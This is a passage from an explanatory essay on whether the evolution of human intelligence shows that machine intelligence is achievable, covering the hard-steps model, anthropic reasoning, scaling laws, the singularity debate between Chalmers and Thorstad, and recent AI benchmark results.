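Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have disproved the hard-steps model or that *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. Their strongest point is that Carter treated the environment as if it were always ready. Their explanation works best for the first four billion years. It explains the delay after that much less well, because large animals have lived on Earth for more than 500 million years. Watson sees no fundamental reason why a technological species could not have arisen at any time in that period, and counts the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals as an unlikely step.

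Watson, whose paper came out six months after theirs, accepts that the environment caused long delays and adds them to his model. If *D* is the total time during which the next step could not happen, the expected time of the last step becomes:

(*n* × *T* + *D*) / (*n* + 1)

He estimates *D* at about 1.5 billion years. With *T* at 5.7 billion years, two hard steps would put the expected date at 4.3 billion years after Earth formed, and three would put it at about 4.7 billion. The actual date is between these, so the estimate falls from four hard steps to two or three. One of them is the origin of humans, which leaves one or two in the distant past, probably photosynthesis and eukaryotes.

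Astronomers may be able to test part of this disagreement with telescopes. If oxygen-producing photosynthesis was a hard step, almost no other planet should have an atmosphere rich in oxygen. If there were no hard steps, many planets where life has existed for long enough should have such an atmosphere. Oxygen can also form without life, so Watson recommends looking for methane alongside it, since the two gases react with each other and wouldn't last together unless something kept producing them. But finding such a planet would only show that photosynthesis was likely to evolve, and the step from clever animals to human-level intelligence could still be very rare.

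### Whether evolution would go past the human level

Even if evolution produced human-level intelligence on every replay, it might stop there. Conway Morris's examples of convergence can't show whether it would go further, because no lineage has. The hard-steps model can't show this either, because it covers only the steps that led to humans.

The lack of anything more intelligent than humans isn't evidence of a limit, however. Humans began to ask these questions almost as soon as they were able to. If intelligence increases gradually, the first species to ask will usually be barely intelligent enough to do so, wherever the upper limit is.

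Other large-brained animals suggest that brains can stop evolving to be larger for a very long time. Elephants' relative brain size has changed little overall in about 20 million years. Whales' relative brain size rose a second time at the origin of the dolphin group, but has otherwise stayed mostly the same for about 30 million years. Human brains have been near their present size for only a few hundred thousand years, too short a time to tell whether they have reached a similar plateau. Extra brain tissue probably also brings less benefit as brains get larger.

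Culture could select for either higher or lower intelligence. When a society has more knowledge to pass on, better learners gain more, and in González-Forero's model this benefit outweighs the disadvantages of a large brain. People also compete with one another, so being slightly cleverer than one's rivals may remain useful no matter how clever everyone is.

On the other hand, people imitate each other, as Darwin pointed out. If everyone can copy a better trap, the inventor's family gains little over its neighbours, and selection for inventiveness weakens. People can also rely on others' skills instead of developing their own, which is why cooperation led to smaller brains in González-Forero and Gardner's model. Selection favours people who have more surviving children, and in a society where nearly all children survive, intelligence may have little effect on how many a person has. Because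 of culture, the selection that produced human intelligence is therefore not guaranteed to continue, and its direction could now vary between societies and over time.

Even if selection continues as before, it is slow. At the average rate of the past two million years, brain volume would have grown by less than 3 cubic centimetres in the 5,000 years since people invented writing. Another million years would increase it from about 1,350 to about 2,000 cubic centimetres, although nobody knows how much more intelligent that would make people.

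In the same 5,000 years, culture greatly increased what people can do. *The Evolution of Intelligence* (2013) gives the example of people who talk across the globe using devices made of substances that don't occur in nature. No one person could design and build such a device from raw materials, but a society can. If superhuman intelligence includes what large groups achieve together, humans passed the level of any individual long ago without larger brains. If it means a single mind that outperforms people at nearly everything, biological evolution has not produced one. A species with advanced technology could change its own abilities much sooner than natural selection would.

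## From evolved brains to superhuman machines

Several writers have argued that if evolution could produce human intelligence, people can build machines that match it, because engineers can aim at intelligence directly and study existing brains. Natural selection had no such aim and may have needed a lot of luck to produce intelligence.

### The argument from evolution to engineering

Moravec (1976), in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, compared building intelligent machines to achieving flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that flying was possible long before people managed it, and within a few decades of the first aeroplanes, aircraft far outperformed these animals. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, an essay revised in 1978, he added the general principle that if something evolved, designing something equally good can't be impossibly hard.

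He thought AI researchers lacked computing power more than ideas. By his estimate, their computers were about a million times too slow to match human vision. He expected clumsy programs to work on fast enough computers, just as a badly shaped aircraft will fly if its engine is powerful enough.

Moravec counted elephants and whales as evidence for his argument. He wrote that every animal with near-human intelligence has about 100 billion neurons, and that humans are "probably not the most individually intelligent animal on the planet". (In the revised essay, "probably" became "perhaps".) This amounts to rejecting a premise of the large-brain objection, which takes it for granted that elephants and whales are less intelligent than humans. Several of his claims about animals have not held up:

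| Moravec's claim in 1976 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Elephant brains are six times as large as human ones | About 3.4 times |
| Killer whale brains are seven times as large | About 4.6 times |
| Near-human intelligence takes about 100 billion neurons | Humans have 86 billion, but a rook has about 1.5 billion and does well on tests designed for apes' abilities |
| Whales and humans shared an ancestor 30 million years ago | At least 85 million years ago |

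Moravec's later *Robots That Rove* lowers the first two figures to three and five times. Some of his evidence about octopuses came from films. In one, an octopus probed a corked bowl containing a lobster, returned to its den several times, and finally pulled out the cork. He wondered what giant squid could do if small octopuses could do this, but hardly anyone had ever watched a giant squid.

These mistakes do little to weaken the comparison with flight, which needs only one intelligent species, but they weaken the claim about raw power more. Moravec himself thought that some birds were as clever as the cleverest mammals, which is hard to reconcile with a requirement of 100 billion neurons.

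*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) objects to Moravec's emphasis on computing power. It is archived under the initials JMC, probably those of the AI pioneer John McCarthy. The commenter thought that even a billion times more computing power might not be enough without new ideas, and that existing computers might already be fast enough with the right programs. The commenter also thought humans are probably the most intelligent animal.

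Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put the evolutionary argument into premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
2. If evolution did this, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something stops people from using that ability.

By "before long" Chalmers means within centuries. The things that might stop people include disasters, a lack of interest, and deliberate prevention.

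The second premise is reasonable if evolution succeeded because the problem is fairly easy. People have foresight and evolution does not, so they should be faster. But if evolution succeeded through an extraordinary run of luck, its success gives engineers little reason for confidence. Chalmers recognises this and counts extraordinary luck as a way of rejecting the first premise. The argument therefore depends on how lucky evolution was.

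### How our own existence affects the evidence

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether the evidence can rule out Hard Intelligence, in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life develops human-level intelligence. Because of the observation selection effect, the answer depends on how observers should reason about their own existence. Philosophers have two main proposals:

- **The self-sampling assumption (SSA).** You should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers who actually exist in some group, such as all intelligent beings.
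- **The self-indication assumption (SIA).** Your existence is also evidence that many observers exist. Other things being equal, you should favour theories on which there are more of them.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If a fair coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, God creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the rooms, and later learn that its number is 10 or lower.

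| | Before you learn the room number | After you learn it |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Heads and tails are equally likely | Heads is 100 times as likely |
| SSA with SIA | Tails is 100 times as likely | Heads and tails are equally likely |

Under SSA, a low number favours heads because everyone gets a low number if the coin lands heads, but only 1% do if it lands tails. SIA initially favours tails because tails creates 100 times as many people, but the low number cancels out this preference.

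SIA implies that Hard Intelligence is almost certainly false. If most planets with life produce observers, there are 10^1000 times as many observers as there would be under Hard Intelligence, so SIA multiplies the odds against Hard Intelligence by 10^1000. Other evidence favouring Hard Intelligence by a trillion trillion to one would make no practical difference.

SIA does not favour the easiest possible evolution, though. If intelligence evolved very quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years. Advanced civilisations might also run simulations containing huge numbers of observers. The number of observers would then depend mostly on how much computing power the civilisations controlled, and a few of them could use nearly all of it, so Shulman and Bostrom think SIA is compatible with intelligence being considerably rarer than once per solar system.

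SIA lets us draw strong conclusions about biology from very little biological evidence, which is uncomfortable. Stranger still, it implies that anyone who gives the slightest chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept this, but it is a good reason not to rest the evolutionary argument on SIA alone.

Under SSA, our existence favours neither view, so the details of evolution matter more. Suppose echolocation evolves either on all planets with observers or on only 1% of them. Both possibilities seem equally likely at first. Finding echolocation on Earth makes the first possibility 100 times as likely as the second, because observers can exist without it. The same reasoning makes octopuses and crows useful evidence, since humans did not need either to evolve.

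Shulman and Bostrom note two limits to this argument. A crow's brain might work in a way that evolution could not extend to human-level intelligence, much as a chess program can't be developed into a general intelligence. The evolution of nervous systems may also have required great luck, and convergence among these animals can't rule this out, because they all inherited their nervous systems from a common ancestor.

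They also use the hard-steps model, under which more than one hard step is unlikely to have happened in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were four hard steps and humans were the last, each of the other three could have happened at any time in the previous 4.6 billion years. The chance that at least one of them happened in the final 6 million years is about 3 × 6/4,600, or 0.4%.

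This is encouraging for engineers who think an ape-like intelligence would be most of the way to a human one. But the model can't show how hard the remaining step was, and a single step, if hard enough, would make human intelligence extremely rare.

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA strongly supports the claim that intelligence was not exceedingly hard to evolve, and that SSA gives it mixed and perhaps moderate support. This conclusion seems fair. It removes some of the worry that human intelligence was a matter of luck, but leaves open how well engineers can do what evolution did.

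### The computing power needed to repeat evolution

Engineers could in principle avoid having to understand intelligence by simulating evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing speed needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems in one year:

1. About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each has 10^5 neurons, like a fruit fly, they have 10^24 neurons in total.
2. Allowing ten times as many for all animals together gives 10^25.
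3. Nervous systems have existed for less than a billion years. Fitting a billion years into one means running the simulation 10^9 times faster than life, which is equivalent to simulating 10^34 neurons at normal speed.
4. The total is 10^34 times the computing speed needed for each neuron, which depends on how detailed the simulation is.

| Type of simulation | FLOP/s per neuron | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
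| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^40 |
| Neurons divided into many compartments | about 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their assumptions, but the lower end seems to be a mistake, because the same assumptions give 10^34.

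The idea still fails despite this difference. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years. At that rate, reaching 10^31 FLOP/s would take 100 years, reaching 10^34 about 120, and reaching 10^44 almost 190.

Engineers could avoid much of this computation. Much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. A programmer could avoid these problems and select for reasoning directly. Shulman and Bostrom say this could reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, a wide range because nobody knows the true figure. But their estimate leaves out the computation needed to simulate bodies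 and surroundings, which could be enormous if the simulation had to be realistic.

AI developers have not needed to repeat evolution. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. A computer running at 10^34 FLOP/s for a year would perform about 3 × 10^41 operations, more than 10^16 times as many. Machines have made most of their recent progress by learning from data, including a vast amount of human writing.

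The success of machines that learn from human writing is good evidence that engineers can build intelligence, but weak evidence that evolution was likely to produce it. Even if human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke, humans would still have written books, and machines could still learn from them.

### Whether bigger computers will be "whale brains"

Technology writer Kevin Kelly uses whales to argue against equating size with intelligence. In *Brains of White Matter*, published on The Technium, he notes that a sperm whale's brain weighs 8 kg, about six times as much as a human's, and asks, "Will bigger computers just be whale brains?" He thinks much of a large animal's brain serves its large body, and much of the rest is white matter, the insulated wiring that connects distant neurons. As a brain grows, the wiring has to grow faster than the parts that do the computing.

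The available measurements partly support this. White matter makes up about 38% of the cortex's mass in humans, 45% in the minke whale and 50% in the African elephant. But the difference is modest, and both animals still have a greater mass of grey matter than humans do.

Kelly's view of machines is nearly the opposite of Moravec's. He thinks existing computers probably have enough power for AI and lack only the right organisation. He imagines two school students in 2075 who build an intelligent machine from about 100 computer chips made around 2005.

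Experiments with artificial neural networks show that size does help. These networks contain adjustable numbers called parameters, which are loosely comparable to the strengths of synapses. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's prediction error, or loss, falls as the model grows:

loss ∝ (number of parameters)^−0.076

Doubling the number of parameters therefore reduces the loss by about 5%, and a tenfold increase reduces it by about 16%. The rule holds only if the network also gets enough data and training. Kelly's question has a fairly clear answer here, because larger networks of the same design, trained properly, are reliably better at prediction, although the improvement from each doubling is small.

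The amount of data used to train a model can matter more than the model's size. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared two models trained with about the same amount of computing. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Chinchilla had only 70 billion parameters but was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and it did better on most tests. Gopher was somewhat like a whale's brain, which is larger than a human's but does not make the whale more intelligent.

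Results from 2025 show that a model's performance depends heavily on the kind of training it gets. That February, OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model so far. *Introducing GPT-4.5* reports a score of 36.7% on a difficult mathematics competition, compared with 9.3% for the earlier GPT-4o. But o3-mini, a smaller model that OpenAI had trained to reason step by step before answering, scored 87.3%.

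The Chinese company DeepSeek provided a cleaner comparison in January 2025, because it trained the same network further without enlarging it. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the network first answered 15.6% of the questions from that competition correctly. Its score rose to 71% after DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and makes the steps that led to them more likely.

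Progress since then has been fast. When Phan and colleagues published *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects, in January 2025, the best model scored 8%. Later models have scored much higher, some with the help of tools such as web search. The causes of this progress are harder to identify. Better training and the tools contributed, and larger networks may have too.

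Kelly was therefore right that organisation matters, but wrong to suggest that enough hardware already existed. Reinforcement learning made DeepSeek's network much more capable, but the network was already very large. A small network would have done worse even with excellent training, as would a huge one with poor training.

### Why training differs from natural selection

Whale brains and artificial neural networks can both be large, but for different reasons. Selection enlarges a brain region if animals with more of it leave more offspring. The extra tissue may control a trunk, process echoes or, as some biologists suggest, produce heat. Training adjusts every parameter of a network to improve its score on a chosen task. Developers can add parameters and train all of them for that task, and none have to control a body.

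Evolved brains and artificial neural networks also face different limits. A larger brain needs more food and more time to mature, and it has to fit inside a head that a mother can give birth to. A company can give a network more electricity and computers as long as someone pays for them, and the network does not have to survive while it learns.

Animals and machines also acquire and pass on knowledge differently. An elephant that learns the way to a distant waterhole can lead its family there, but its calves do not inherit the memory. Developers can copy a trained network with everything it has learned and run thousands of copies at once. A language model also learns from far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, written by millions of people.

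These differences make the large-brain objection weaker for machines. Elephants show that extra neurons do not guarantee better reasoning if evolution selects for other uses of them, but this is no reason to think extra parameters will be wasted when training rewards reasoning.

Training makes a network good at what developers measure, which may be narrower than what they want. A chess program can beat every human at chess and still be useless for anything else. Animals have to deal with whatever happens to them, so selection favors some general competence even though it has no goal of producing intelligence. Language models are far more general than chess programs because predicting human writing draws on knowledge of nearly every subject, but they can still fail in situations unlike those in their training.

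### From human-level to superhuman intelligence

Evolution has so far gone no further than human intelligence. Chalmers thinks engineers who reach that level are unlikely to stop there, because it would be surprising if evolution had only just reached the highest level possible. He also argues that most ways of building a human-level AI could be improved. If developers produce it with a learning algorithm, they can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. Biological reproduction, the usual way of producing human-level intelligence, can't be improved like this. Copying a human brain into a computer would not lead beyond human intelligence on its own either, because a more accurate copy would not be more intelligent.

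Chalmers then defends a much stronger claim, which the statistician I. J. Good made in 1965. A machine more intelligent than any human would also be better at designing machines, so it could design an even more intelligent one, which could do the same, and so on. Chalmers concludes that this would lead to superintelligence, which he says would be as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

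The argument relies on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. A calculation shows how much depends on it:

1. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th generation is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point.
2. If the gains are 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and keep halving, no generation is ever more than about 21% above the starting point.

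Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious objection of this kind. He replies that small differences in ability can have large effects, citing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer while the average person of his time invented nothing comparable. He adds that even if each gain in intelligence is smaller than the last, machines that are slightly more intelligent and much faster could have a similar effect.

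Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds the Turing example unconvincing. It comes from the beginning of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. Progress can be rapid at such a time, but Chalmers needs rapid progress to continue over many generations of machines. Turing was also unusually good at designing computers, which is not the same as being unusually intelligent. Many of his contemporaries may have been just as intelligent without inventing anything of the kind.

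Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the claim that their intelligence will then grow faster and faster until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. He thinks this claim needs very strong evidence because such growth would be unusual. Rapid growth often slows down. For example, a 1960 model of population growth predicted an infinite number of people by 2026, but growth later slowed.

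He also argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, every billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Computer chips kept improving at a steady rate between 1971 and 2014 only because companies put far more people and money into research, as its productivity fell by a factor of 18.

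A single slow step can also hold back the whole process. If nine-tenths of a computation becomes almost instantaneous and the rest can't be made any faster, the whole runs at most ten times as fast. Designing a better AI may involve building factories and power stations, which takes time however good the programming is. Chips also face physical limits, such as overheating and the size of atoms.

These are good reasons to doubt that intelligence will grow explosively for long, but much weaker reasons to doubt that machines will become superhuman, because growth can slow and still continue well past the human level. The chip industry also shows that progress can continue despite falling productivity if the amount of research grows quickly enough. Once AI systems can do research, developers can increase the amount by running more copies. Thorstad replies that the remaining problems would still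 get harder, whoever works on them. The outcome depends on whether the amount of research or the difficulty rises faster, which nobody has observed over many generations of self-improving machines.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess and Go. This is less damaging than it sounds, because strength in these games is measured on the Elo scale, where a player who is 400 points ahead should outscore the opponent by about ten to one, and a player 800 points ahead by about 100 to one. A linear rise in Elo is therefore an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Chalmers acknowledges that whether intelligence "explodes" depends partly on the scale one chooses.

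Two papers take positions between these. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* considers the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that AI systems could improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety. *Rebooting the singularity* defends a version of the hypothesis that requires only a period of rapid technological progress once AI can contribute to AI research. AI already contributes to this research, and by late 2026 it was writing most of the leading laboratories' code, though by Thorstad's standard this is still evidence from only one point on the curve.

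### Where machines already exceed humans

Machines have been better than the best humans at chess and Go for years, and by late 2026 they also outperformed people at much less restricted tasks. As early as July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best secondary-school students. Both scored high enough for a gold medal, which only about a tenth of the contestants won.

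In June 2025, Microsoft AI reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that its system correctly diagnosed 85.5% of a set of very hard cases, compared with about 20% for experienced physicians. The cases were simulations in which the system and the physicians asked questions and ordered tests. Unlike in ordinary practice, the physicians could not consult colleagues or reference works, so the comparison favours the machine. The result does not show that the system could do the parts of a doctor's job other than diagnosis.

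In the 2025 Atlantic hurricane season, a Google DeepMind model predicted storm paths more accurately, on average, than the official forecasts of the US National Hurricane Center.

None of this meets Shulman and Bostrom's standard for human-level machine intelligence, which is to match people in virtually all domains of interest. A machine can be far above the human level in one domain and below it in another, or even both within a single activity. Data published by the robotaxi company Waymo indicate that its driverless cars have about 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Yet in December 2025 the company had to recall its software because some of the cars had driven past school buses that had stopped for children, which American drivers learn not to do before they get a licence.
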